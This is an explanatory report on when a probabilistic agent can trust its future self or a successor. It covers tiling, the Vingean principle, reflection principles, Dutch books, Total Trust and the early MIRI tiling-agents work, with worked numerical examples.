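# How far a probabilistic agent can trust its own expected-utility judgments

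## What it means for an agent to trust its own judgments

An agent that plans ahead has to rely on judgments it has not made yet. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence study when an agent's current probabilities and preferences justify letting a later version of itself, or another agent it builds, decide in its place.

Suppose an agent must send a truck out tomorrow, either along the coast or over a mountain pass. In clear weather, the pass route is worth 100 points and the coast route 80. In a storm, the pass closes and that route is worth nothing, while the coast route is still worth 40. The agent can choose the route tonight or leave the choice to its future self in the morning. Its future self will know more, but the agent cannot tell tonight what that self will conclude.

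The agent's *credence* in a statement is the probability it gives to that statement. Tonight its credence in a storm is 0.5. The *expected utility* of an option is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. The coast road has an expected utility of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60, and the pass has 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so an agent that had to choose tonight would take the coast. The agent's *successor* is tomorrow's version of it, or any other agent it might build to make decisions in its place. A *handoff* is leaving the choice to a successor. If the successor knows the weather and picks the better road, the handoff has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70.

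The extra 10 points depend on the successor choosing well. A wrong choice loses 20 points in clear weather and 40 in a storm, or 30 on average. If the successor has a chance q of choosing wrongly in either weather, the handoff is worth 70 − 30q, which is more than 60 as long as q is below one third. So the agent can gain by relying on a successor it knows to be fallible, provided it has some idea how likely the successor is to choose wrongly.

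### Trust, self-modification and tiling

Tonight's agent could also rewrite its own program so that tomorrow's version takes the coast road whatever the weather. This would be a *self-modification*, an action that changes how the agent will decide later. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of modification. A trustor trusts a trustee when the trustor would not prefer to modify the trustee, given the chance. Both are "agent-moments", meaning an agent at the time of a single decision, so tonight's version and tomorrow's count as two. Trust is also relative to a list of possible modifications, since an agent might not want to make its successor take the coast road but still want to correct its successor's map.

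A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them in itself or its successors. The properties then repeat from one version to the next, like the pattern on a tiled floor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) uses tiling to test agent designs. He argues that something is wrong with a design if an agent with that design would turn itself into something else if it could. He thinks most existing decision theories fail this test.

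Accurate estimates are not always enough for an agent to trust its later self, in the sense of not wanting to interfere with it. For example, an agent may want to deter attacks by promising to retaliate. Once an attack has happened, retaliating would only leave it worse off, so an agent that considers only what it can still gain or lose will not follow through. Foreseeing this, it has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand into an agent that would retaliate, even though its later self would estimate the consequences of retaliation correctly. Demski and colleagues make this complaint about causal and evidential decision theory, the two most popular accounts of rational choice. A tiling theorem therefore needs some further assumption to rule out situations like this one.

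Tiling arguments also tend to involve more and more of an agent's properties. If the argument that an agent will keep property A relies on property B, then B has to persist too, which is why Demski and colleagues study whole designs. They leave hardware details out of the design, provided that the hardware runs the software faithfully.

Under these definitions, the trustor and trustee can be different agents, not only the same agent at two different times. Demski and colleagues also apply the definitions to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and to an AI system that should be content to let people correct it or switch it off.

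### Approving a successor without predicting it

An agent could easily trust a successor whose actions it could predict exactly, because it could check whether it liked the result of each one. But a successor is useful mostly because it will know or work out things that the present agent has not. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if a parent agent could check what its successor would do in every scenario, it would already know the successor's decisions, and the successor would not be smarter in any way. An agent must therefore be able to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this requirement the *Vingean principle* in 2013, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

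The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make or how Kasparov would answer them. But according to *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016), they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, and from this they could conclude that it was trying to win and was good at it. That belief was abstract and well justified, and it was enough for them to decide to run the program.

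In a formal theory, the principle restricts how the present agent may refer to its successor's actions. Yudkowsky describes this as mentioning those actions only inside quantifiers, which are phrases like "for every action that". The agent may reason that whatever road its successor takes, the successor will have chosen it because it rated that road highest, and its ratings are good, but it may not reason that its successor will take the pass and that the pass will yield 100.

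An agent needs this kind of trust even when it is not building a superhuman successor. A chess player who decides to think for another minute cannot predict what it will think, but would not bother if it expected to end up trying to lose. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a driver who plans a route through a new city without planning every step, and trusts a future self to fill in the rest.

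In the abstract printed in *New report*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected utility maximization fails to reflect the Vingean principle. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the textbook theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Although the theory deals with choice under uncertainty, it lets the agent be uncertain only about facts such as the weather, not about the results of thinking. For such an agent, "my successor will act rationally" amounts to "my successor will follow this particular policy, which I can write out now".

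### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of computations

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference between empirical and logical uncertainty with a box. A ball dropped into the top passes through a complicated machine and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box will be unsure where the ball will come out. This uncertainty is *empirical*, because they lack a fact about the world. Someone with the complete blueprint may be just as unsure, because the machine is too complicated to trace through. They have all the facts but lack the result of a calculation. The literature mostly calls this "logical uncertainty", though Demski thinks in hindsight that "computational uncertainty" would have been the clearer name.

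The truck example can involve both kinds of uncertainty. The weather is an empirical matter. Now suppose the agent must also deliver forty parcels on the way and leaves a program running overnight to find the best order. The agent already has the map, the addresses and the program, which together determine the answer, but it does not yet know what the answer is. By morning, a weather report and the finished calculation will have changed its successor's estimates in ways that tonight's agent cannot foresee.

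In the weather report example, trust follows from ordinary probability theory without further assumptions. Suppose the report is right 80% of the time in either weather, and tonight's agent has a credence of 0.5 in a storm. Its successor will update by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence), reaching 0.8 if the report predicts a storm and 0.2 if it doesn't. Supposing that the successor's credence will be 0.8 therefore amounts to supposing that the report predicts a storm, and given that report, tonight's agent would also assign 0.8. The successor's expected credence also equals the agent's current one, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

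The argument works because tonight's agent has already spread its credence over the possible reports and knows what each would imply. The same argument does not apply to the parcels. Only one answer is consistent with the map and the program, so the textbook theory requires the agent to give that answer probability 1 before running anything. An agent that cannot compute the answer in its head, and gives some ordering a credence of 0.3, has already broken the rules from which the agreement followed. Its views tonight and tomorrow might still agree, but showing this requires a different argument. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as a serious gap. Bayesian updating is the main way theorists know of treating an agent as unified over time, and an agent with limited computing power cannot do it in full, so its actions on Monday may work against its actions on Tuesday.

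### Exact trust and ε-trust

Write X for some quantity the agent cares about, and E for the agent's expectation, its average weighted by present credences. Exact trust in a successor's estimate of X is the condition

E[X | successor's estimate of X is x] = x, for every value x the estimate might take.

The left side is the present agent's expectation of X, given that its successor's estimate is x. If X is the utility of taking the pass, the condition expresses trust in the successor's *utility estimates*. If X is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the expectation of X is the credence in the statement, and the condition expresses trust in the successor's *probabilities*. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle is the version for an agent's credences and those of its future self.

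An agent cannot reasonably expect its own judgments to be exactly right, because real machines sometimes miscalculate and no agent knows its own hardware and surroundings well enough to expect that precision. In formal logic, Löb's theorem implies that an agent that accepts as true everything its own system proves runs into contradiction.

The tolerant form lets the two sides differ by a small amount ε, the *tolerance*:

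| E[X | successor's estimate of X is x] − x | ≤ ε, for every such x.

An agent for which this holds has *ε-trust* in the successor's estimate of X. This is a working definition. The literature has no standard one, and each of the later results uses its own variant.

Suppose a successor reports a credence of 0.70 that the pass will be open, and the agent finds that events given a credence of 0.70 in past reports happened 68% of the time. If the agent has no other reason to discount or believe the new report, its own credence given the report is 0.68, which differs from the reported credence by 0.02. The agent can then rely on the report with a tolerance of ε = 0.02, but not with a tolerance of 0.01.

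Whether the 0.02 difference in probability matters depends on the decision. If the prize is 100 points when the pass is open and nothing otherwise, the successor values the gamble at 70 points and the present agent, given the report, values it at 68. They will disagree about whether to gamble only if the alternative is worth between 68 and 70 points. If the alternative is a sure 69, the successor would gamble and, by the present agent's estimate, lose one point on average. Both would gamble if the alternative were a sure 60, so the error would do no harm. With a prize of 10,000 points, the same 0.02 changes the value of the gamble by 200 points.

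The record also has to be long enough to show an error this small. Over 100 independent reports, a source whose reports of 0.70 were exactly right would often score 68%, since chance moves the figure by four or five percentage points. Over 10,000 reports, chance moves it by about half a point, so a shortfall of two points is hard to attribute to chance. A good record at 0.70 also does not show how accurate the successor is at 0.99. If its reports of 0.99 come true 95% of the time, the agent needs a tolerance of at least 0.04 to cover reports at both levels.

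All these expectations are the present agent's own. Demski and colleagues likewise stipulate that the probabilities in their formalism represent the agent's subjective beliefs, not objective facts. ε-trust relates the agent's estimates to its successor's, but it doesn't ensure that either set is accurate. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs can have ε-trust in a successor that shares them, and both will be wrong.

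### From good estimates to good choices

After a handoff, the successor usually picks the option with the highest estimated value, the *argmax*, and acts on it. Trusting that choice requires more than trusting each estimate individually.

Part of the trouble is the optimizer's curse. Suppose two roads are each worth exactly 50, and the successor's estimate for each is independently 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds. Neither estimate is biased, since the errors cancel on average. But the successor takes the road that looks better, and at least one estimate will be 60 three times out of four. The average estimate for the chosen road is therefore 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55, but the road is worth only 50. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, the agent will be predictably disappointed. The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the typical value, as Bayes' rule would, though they warn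 that the calculation is often infeasible and that the result is only as good as the prior beliefs behind it.

Exact trust would already have excluded this successor. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, whereas exact trust requires the present agent's expectation, given an estimate, to equal that estimate. An agent that knows both roads are worth 50 will still expect 50 after hearing an estimate of 60, so it misses the trust condition by 10.

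But a successor can meet the test on every estimate separately and still choose badly. In the example of the coast and the pass, a successor might read only the coast traffic report. It would rate the coast correctly, at 80 in clear weather and 40 in a storm, but always rate the pass at 50, ignoring what the coast report implies about it. Tonight's agent can trust both estimates exactly, because the pass is worth 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 50. Yet in clear weather this successor takes the coast for 80 and forgoes 100, and in a storm it takes the pass, rated at 50 against 40, and gets nothing. Since it picks the worse road in both cases, the handoff is worth only 40 on average, and the agent would do better to commit to the coast road tonight for 60.

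The remedy is to condition on all the successor's estimates together. Suppose that, given the full list, the present agent's expectation for each option is within ε of the successor's estimate. If the successor picks option A because its estimate a is at least as high as its estimate b for option B, the agent expects at least a − ε from A and at most b + ε from B. The agent therefore expects B to be better than A by at most 2ε. The traffic-reading successor fails this stronger test by a wide margin, because when it rates the coast at 80, the agent expects 100 from the pass and the successor's estimate is only 50.

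Other formulations put the condition on comparisons or choices. In the essay *Whose expected value?*, an agent expects more from X than from Y exactly when it expects an ideal agent's estimate to be higher for X than for Y. This constrains the ranking but not the size of the estimates. Demski and colleagues assume a condition on the argmax itself, which they call Faith in Joint Argmax. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes relaxing that condition by a one-sided additive error whose average over time shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Such an error may be large on a particular day, which the fixed ε of the working definition does not allow.

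## Reflection principles in philosophy since 1983

When tomorrow's credence depends only on an honest reading of a weather report, tonight's agent can adopt it as soon as it learns what it will be. The statistician Michael Goldstein in 1983 and Bas van Fraassen in 1984 made this agreement between present and future credences a general requirement of rationality. Van Fraassen called the requirement *Reflection*. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

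c₀(A | c₁(A) = r) = r,

where c₀ is the agent's present credence function and c₁ its credence function at some later time. Supposing that it will later have credence r in A, the agent has credence r in A now.

It follows that the agent's present credence in A equals its expected future credence. Many philosophers state Reflection in this averaged form, which is weaker. Suppose an agent thinks tonight that the weather report is right 60% of the time, but knows that in the morning it will treat the report as 80% reliable. Its credence in a storm is 0.5, and it expects to move to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average is 0.5, so the averaged form holds. But the agent will move to 0.8 only if the report predicts a storm, and tonight its credence in a storm given that report is only 0.6, so the stronger form fails. The agent expects to overreact to either report, and the two errors cancel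 in the average.

### The Dutch-book argument

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each of which an agent's credences make acceptable, that together guarantee the agent a loss. Van Fraassen argued that an agent who violates Reflection is vulnerable to a Dutch book. The argument assumes that an agent with credence p in A will buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays one dollar if A is true.

The agent that expects to overreact to the weather report makes up to three bets with a bookie who knows its credences but knows no more about the weather than it does.

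1. Tonight, the agent sells the bookie a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if there is a storm. The sale stands only if the agent's credence in a storm is 0.8 in the morning, and otherwise the bookie gets the $60 back. The price is fair tonight, because the agent's credence in a storm is 0.6 on that condition.
2. Also tonight, they bet $10 at even odds on the agent's future credence. The agent wins if it reaches 0.8 and loses if it doesn't. This too is fair, since the agent gives each outcome a probability of 0.5.
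3. In the morning, if its credence has reached 0.8, the agent buys a ticket from the bookie for $80 that pays $100 if there is a storm. By its new credence, the price is fair.

The agent's gains and losses in dollars are:

| | Credence 0.8, storm | Credence 0.8, no storm | Credence not 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −40 | +60 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Bet 3 | +20 | −80 | no bet |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

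In the first and third bets, the agent in effect sells a ticket for $60 and buys it back for $80. The second bet spreads the loss so that the agent also loses if it never buys the ticket back. In general, let n be the agent's present credence in A given that its future credence will be r, and let d be the probability it gives to that future credence. The agent then loses d(r − n) per dollar of stake, which here comes to 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 = $10. If n is larger than r, the bookie takes the other side of every bet, so this book fails only if n = r.

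*Conditionalization*, the main Bayesian rule for learning, says that an agent who learns E should adopt the credences it already had conditional on E. The usual argument for it uses three bets of the same form as those in the argument for Reflection, so a counterexample to Reflection seemed to threaten conditionalization as well.

### Expected drunkenness and memory loss

Someone on the way to a party might expect to be drunk by midnight and 99% confident then that they can drive home safely. Reflection requires them to be that confident now, because they expect to be later. But they know that the alcohol will cause that confidence. The philosopher David Christensen made the same point in 1991 with an invented drug, LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that they will take LSQ gives a person no reason to expect to fly.

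William Talbott's example, also from 1991, involves only forgetting. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that you will eventually forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Your credence that you had it tonight will then be 0.1. Reflection would require your credence to be 0.1 now, even though you are eating the spaghetti.

Frank Arntzenius showed in 2003 that Reflection can fail even when the agent's memory does not. In his example, monks toss a fair coin and take you to Shangri-La over the mountains if it lands heads, or by sea if it lands tails. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains when you arrive. On the mountain path, you are certain of your route, but you know that your credence in having taken it will drop to 0.5 after you arrive. Although nobody will have altered your memory,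 you will no longer be able to rely on it, because you would have the same memories if you had come by sea.

Cases of forgetting suggest a backward version of the principle, in which an agent defers to its earlier credences. A person who has forgotten what they ate, and then learns how confident they were about it at the table, should adopt that earlier credence. The forward and backward rules can be combined by having the agent defer to whichever state, earlier or later, it considers better placed to judge. This works for a single change, but if the agent first forgets something and then learns something else, neither its earliest nor its latest credences are a good guide. It then has to estimate what it would have believed had it learned without forgetting.

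### Qualified and Distorted Reflection

Briggs offers two repairs. *Qualified Reflection* keeps the equation exact but applies only to an agent that is certain that it will conditionalize on whatever evidence it receives and that this evidence will be true. The agent must also know its present credences, be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update, and have a list of possible bodies of evidence, exactly one of which will be its total evidence. Under these assumptions, Reflection follows from the probability axioms. A future credence of r in A shows only that the agent will have received one of the bodies of evidence conditional on which its present credence in A is r, and averaging r over all of these gives r.

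LSQ breaks the first condition if it distorts the user's reasoning, and the second if it produces false evidence that would justify the belief. Forgetting also breaks the first condition. Briggs accepts the exact principle in one case that others had offered as a counterexample. A scientist at a small university believes she has made a discovery, but knows that scientists in her position usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reasons. If she expects to respond correctly to true evidence that isn't misleading, then given that she will come to doubt the result, she should doubt it now.

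Even a slight suspicion that it will misjudge its evidence puts an agent outside Qualified Reflection. *Distorted Reflection* covers such an agent by subtracting a correction:

c₀(A | c₁(A) = r) = r − D_r,

where D_r = Σ_W [r − c₀(A | W)] × c₀(W) / c₀(c₁(A) = r).

Each W combines one possible body of evidence with the fact that the agent's later credence in A is r. The term in square brackets is the amount by which r exceeds the credence that the agent now thinks W supports. The fraction is the probability of W given that the later credence is r. D_r is therefore the agent's expected overconfidence if its later credence is r, and it is negative if the agent expects to be underconfident. The agent that overreacts to the weather report can reach 0.8 only by hearing a storm forecast, so its correction is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

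Briggs works through a case from Patrick Maher. Your friend Persi, a magician, will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so eloquent that you will believe him completely either way. If he reports heads, the probability is 0.9 that he knows it and 0.05 that he has guessed correctly, so your present credence in heads given that report is 0.95. The report will make you certain of heads, so the correction is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and your present credence in heads, given that you will be certain of it, should be 0.95.

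Now suppose that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but you will not take this into account. You can become certain of heads in two ways. A fast report of heads has probability 0.05, and heads is then only 50% likely. A slow report of heads has probability 0.45, and heads is then certain. The correction is (0.5 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.45) / 0.5 = 0.05, as before. A small error that is sure to happen can therefore require the same correction as a large error that is unlikely.

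The correction can be large even when a malfunction is rare. In Briggs's extended version of the LSQ case, one extraordinary piece of evidence, such as God announcing from the clouds that you can fly, would justify a credence of 0.99. On any other evidence, the right credence is 0.001. If the announcement has a probability of 0.001 and there is a 1% chance that you will take LSQ, a future credence of 0.99 is about ten times as likely to come from the drug as from the announcement. Your present credence that you can fly, given that you will be so confident, should then be about 0.09, a correction of about 0.90. If the chance of taking the drug is one in 10,000, the correction falls to about 0.09 and the credence rises to about 0.90. So a low rate of malfunction does not by itself justify trusting a surprising conclusion. The rate must also be low compared with the chance of reaching that conclusion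 legitimately.

Distorted Reflection is an identity of the probability calculus. The terms of D_r sum to r − c₀(A | c₁(A) = r), so the equation holds for any agent with coherent credences, whatever it expects of its future self. Briggs compares its usefulness to that of Bayes' theorem, which also breaks a number that is hard to estimate into easier ones. In this report's terms, an agent has ε-trust in its future credence in A exactly when D_r lies between −ε and ε for every r it might reach. Briggs sets no such bound, but argues that an agent that is close to certain it will update correctly should come close to obeying Reflection.

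A small correction doesn't always mean that the agent expects to judge well. Suppose it will reach a credence of 0.7 on either of two equally likely bodies of evidence, one of which supports 0.4 and the other 1. The errors of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel, so D_r is zero, although the future credence will be off by 0.3 in either case. Briggs calls such agreement a lucky coincidence, which comes from the agent's ignorance of how it will go wrong.

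If sober people at parties may violate Reflection, something must be wrong with the Dutch-book argument against them. Briggs argues that a Dutch book can reveal either incoherence or mere *self-doubt*. To tell them apart, Briggs holds fixed the bets that the agent's actual credences support and asks what those bets would pay in every possible situation, including those in which the agent would have had other credences. Incoherent credences lead to a loss in every situation. Suppose the agent that fears overreacting to the weather report does not reach 0.8 in the morning. It has then made only the first two bets, and these would have won it $70 if its credence had reached 0.8 and no storm had come. Its credences therefore do not lead to a loss in every situation, as they would if they broke the probability axioms. By the same test, the Dutch book for conditionalization does reveal incoherence,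 provided that the agent can't be mistaken about its evidence, so we can keep conditionalization without accepting Reflection.

### Experts that are unsure of their own credences

Qualified Reflection assumes that the agent knows its own credences. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, describes what happens without this assumption. Three engineers share complicated evidence about whether a plane is safe, and disagree about whether it shows that the controls handle smoothly. Hiedi is sure that it does and has a credence of 0.9 that the plane is safe. Lois is sure that it doesn't and has a credence of 0.5. Mil is inclined to agree with Lois but respects Hiedi's greater expertise, and so settles on 0.7. Mil is still unsure whether the evidence supports 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

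Suppose Mil learns that 0.7 was the right response to the evidence. If her evidence is treated as the expert, Reflection would keep her credence at 0.7. But she has also learned that Hiedi was wrong, and she had raised her credence out of respect for Hiedi, so she should now lower it to 0.6. Dorst draws on a theorem by the economist Dov Samet, which implies that Reflection can hold throughout a finite model only if the agent is certain that it has no uncertainty of this kind.

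*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a general explanation of why an agent can't always adopt an expert's credences unchanged. An "expert" here is any source of probabilities an agent might defer to, such as a better-informed person, a body of evidence or the agent's future self. A *modest* expert is uncertain what its own credences are. If an agent supposes that the expert's credence function is ρ, it is certain, under that supposition, that the function is ρ. A modest expert whose credence function is ρ lacks that certainty, so the agent can't adopt ρ unchanged.

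One of their examples has two possible states, say a storm and clear weather. The agent gives each a probability of 0.5. The expert's credence in a storm will be 0.9 if there is a storm and 0.2 if the weather is clear, and everyone knows this. Given that the expert's credence is 0.9, the agent can infer that there is a storm, so its own credence is 1. The expert can't infer this, because it isn't sure that its credence is 0.9. Even the averaged form of Reflection fails, since the expert's expected credence in a storm is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, while the agent's credence is 0.5. Yet the expert's credence is closer to the truth than the agent's in both states.

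In 2013 Adam Elga defended a principle called *New Reflection*, which allows for modesty. Supposing that the expert's credence function is ρ, the agent should adopt the credences that ρ would yield after the expert had learned this fact:

c(A | expert's function is ρ) = ρ(A | expert's function is ρ).

In the example, an expert who learned that its credence was 0.9 would become certain of a storm, as the agent does. But Dorst and colleagues show that New Reflection also permits deference to an expert who is always wrong. Let the expert's credence in a storm be 0.2 when there is a storm and 0.8 when the weather is clear. If the expert learned that its credence was 0.2, it would conclude that there was a storm, and so would the agent, so New Reflection holds. But the expert doesn't know its credence when it has to act. If it must bet a dollar at even odds on the weather, it will always bet the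 wrong way and lose. The agent would expect to break even by choosing a side at random.

Dorst finds the same fault in a less contrived case. A clock has an hour hand but no markings, and a glimpse of it narrows the hand's position to the true hour and the hours on either side. If the hand points at 2, the evidence gives 1, 2 and 3 a probability of one third each, so it makes an odd hour twice as likely as an even one. At every hour, the evidence favors the wrong answer to whether the hour is odd or even, yet New Reflection holds.

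### From trusting credences to trusting choices

Dorst's alternative, *Trust*, replaces the exact value with a threshold. In its simplest form, which Dorst and colleagues call Simple Trust, it reads

c(A | expert's credence in A is at least t) ≥ t.

Trust requires the agent to be at least 90% confident of a storm, given that the expert is. A modest expert may not know that its credence is this high, but learning this should only raise the credence further. Applying the rule to a claim's negation shows that the agent's credence in the claim should be at most s, given that the expert's is. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors, algorithms that assign improving probabilities to mathematical statements, has a similar form. In full, Trust also applies the rule to the expert's conditional credences.

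The expert with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 passes, but the expert that is always wrong and the glimpse of the clock both fail. However, Trust does not guarantee that an agent will want the expert to choose on its behalf. Using a computer search, Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with three possible states. The expert's credences differ from state to state, and it must choose between a gamble and nothing.

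| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the gamble | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Agent's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert's credences in state 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| Expert's credences in state 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Expert's credences in state 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The agent here satisfies Trust for every statement and threshold. But the expert will take the gamble in every state, and the agent expects to lose 0.26 as a result. Conditions on credences in single statements don't rule this out because the gamble's value depends on all three states together.

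*Total Trust* extends the condition to every quantity X that has a numerical value in each state:

E[X | expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t.

If X is the gamble, the expert's estimate of X is certain to be at least 0.30, but the agent's is −0.26, so Total Trust fails. The difference between two options is also a quantity, so an agent with Total Trust must be able to rely on the expert's comparisons of options as well as the expert's estimates of each option. The successor that reads only the coast traffic report therefore fails too.

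Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust, a condition on estimates, is equivalent to a condition on decisions that they call *Value*. An agent values an expert if, for every set of options, it expects at least as much utility from letting the expert choose as from choosing any one option now. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. The equivalence connects credences to expected utility, because an agent that totally trusts an expert will approve of leaving any decision to that expert.

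One half of the proof shows that Value fails whenever Total Trust does. Suppose that when the expert's estimate of X is at least 60, the agent expects X to be worth only 50, and that the expert's other possible estimates are all below 55. If the choice is between X and a sure 55, the expert will take X whenever its estimate is at least 60, but the agent expects X to be worth 5 points less than the sure 55 in those cases. The agent would therefore rather take the sure 55 now than let the expert choose.

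The other half, that Total Trust implies Value, is easiest to see with two options, A and B, leaving ties aside. The expert chooses A when its estimate of A − B is positive. By Total Trust, the agent then also expects A to be at least as good as B. The same holds with the options reversed, so the agent never expects to gain by fixing its choice in advance. With more options, the argument uses the difference between one option and the result of letting the expert choose. If Value fails, then for some option the expert's estimate of this difference is positive exactly when it chooses that option. But the difference is then zero, because the option is what the expert has chosen, and this contradicts Total Trust.

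Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every scoring method under which an agent expects its own estimate to score best. Dorst and colleagues stress that the equivalence requires all of these methods, because an agent can expect an expert's credences to do better on a single popular measure, such as squared error, and still not trust the expert even in the simple sense.

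### What an agent can learn from its own bets

An agent that has Total Trust in its future self can still violate Reflection. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) argue that whether a bookie can exploit such an agent depends on what the agent can learn about its credences from its own actions. An agent is *introspective* if it is certain what its own credences are.

In their example, an agent has a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads. If it lands heads, the agent will become certain of heads, and if it lands tails, the agent's credence will stay at 0.5. Its expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.75. Zollman and Dorst describe two agents in this position. The *unstable* agent always knows its own credences. If its credence stays at 0.5, it starts to treat as possible something it had ruled out, that the coin landed heads without making it certain.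 The *non-introspective* agent remembers that heads would have made it certain, but after tails it can't tell that its credence is 0.5, so it can't work out how the coin landed.

Suppose first that the agent must post its credences as prices. Today the bookie pays the agent $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Tomorrow he does nothing if the price has risen to $1, but sells the agent two such tickets if it is still $0.50. If the coin lands heads, the agent loses $0.50, because it received $0.50 for the ticket and must pay out $1. If the coin lands tails, the agent also loses $0.50, because it received $0.50 for the first ticket and then paid $1 for two worthless ones.

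The bookie can get the same result without posted prices, by watching which bets the agent accepts. He buys ten tickets on heads for $5 and the next day offers to sell one back for $0.99. Only an agent that is certain of heads will accept. If the agent refuses, the bookie knows the coin landed tails and sells the agent twenty tickets on heads for $10. The agent loses $4.99 after heads and $5 after tails.

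A non-introspective agent can defend itself in both cases by observing its own actions. If it notices that it is about to post a price of $0.50 or refuse the test bet, it can infer that the coin landed tails. But then it has become introspective, and it stops violating Reflection as soon as it acts in a way that reveals its credences.

In a third arrangement, the bookie must fix all his offers in advance, regardless of what the agent does. The unstable agent is still certain to lose at least $1 on a pair of bets about its own future credences. The non-introspective agent is safe because it will later either have the same credences as today or be certain of the truth, so it expects to do at least as well by leaving any decision to its later self. More generally, Dorst and colleagues had shown that freedom from Dutch books of this kind is equivalent to Value.

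Zollman and Dorst do not decide which arrangement is the right test of coherence, but they conclude that failures of introspection can last only if the link between credence and action is unreliable. An agent might have a credence of 0.6 but act on 0.6 plus a random error, or on a small random sample of the possibilities it has in mind. Taking a bet at even odds would then be only weak evidence that its credence was above 0.5. No bookie could be sure of winning against such an agent, even if its credences violated the probability axioms, and Zollman and Dorst leave open how to define a Dutch book for it.

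### Errors without a tolerance

Random error of this sort gives an agent a natural reason to accept a margin around its future estimates, but Reflection, New Reflection, Trust and Total Trust include no such margin. Zollman and Dorst's model includes random error in how an agent acts, but doesn't set a limit on how much error the agent will accept. Dorst and colleagues do give a version of Reflection for ranges, in which the agent's credence should lie between two values if the expert's does. This version adds no margin either, because the range is the same for the agent and the expert.

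Total Trust permits some errors, even large ones. Suppose an expert on a yes-or-no question reports a probability of 1 a quarter of the time, 0.6 half of the time and 0 the rest. The extreme reports are always right, but the answer is yes after only half of the reports of 0.6. Dorst and colleagues use this case to show that an agent can totally trust an expert on one question without obeying Reflection on it. When the report is at least 0.6, the answer is yes two thirds of the time, which is above the 0.6 that Total Trust requires. The agent still prefers the expert's decisions to its own on any bet about the question, because the information in the extreme reports outweighs the error in the reports of 0.6.

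Errors at the top of the scale are not offset in this way. If the expert's highest report is 0.99 and only 98% of those reports come true, Total Trust fails. The expert will pay $0.985 for a ticket that the agent values at $0.98, so the agent would prefer in advance to refuse the bet, even though the expected loss is only half a cent.

A small change in the expert's credences can also make Total Trust impossible. Dorst and colleagues describe two experts with three possible states each, whose credences differ only when the second state is actual. In that state, the first expert's credences in the three states are 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16, and the second's are 6/16, 8/16 and 2/16. An agent that gives the states equal probability totally trusts the first expert, but no agent that leaves all three states open can totally trust the second. This is because the second expert, if offered a gamble that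 pays 5, −1 and −10 in the three states, will take it only in the second state, where it loses 1.

A version of Total Trust that tolerates such small failures needs a limit on the stakes, or an error allowance that grows with them. A fixed allowance ε is not enough. If the agent's expectation had to be at least t − ε for every quantity X, the condition would also apply to 1,000 times X, and dividing by 1,000 would leave a permitted error of only ε/1,000 for X. Larger multiples shrink the permitted error toward zero, which brings back the exact principle. Zollman and Dorst mention techniques that might put an upper bound on the expected loss from acting on noisy credences, but leave that for future work.

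## From proofs to expected utility, 2012–2013

Reflection and Total Trust concern agents that have probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began with agents that have none and act only on mathematical proof. They asked how such an agent could approve building another agent like itself. They refined their answers with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and again at a workshop in April 2013. In June, MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) announced the first draft of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A revised draft followed in October.

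Yudkowsky explained the choice of proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his post presenting the draft. An agent that rewrites itself many times must avoid a separate chance of disaster at each rewrite. Testing a rewrite on sample problems leaves such a chance, while a proof removes it if its axioms are true. He also pointed out that early self-modifications would happen inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than most of the world.

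He did not expect a realistic AI to work this way, and he compared the problem to chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, but he thought that someone who doesn't know even that is confused about the game and has no hope of building a player with limited computing power.

### An agent that acts only on proof

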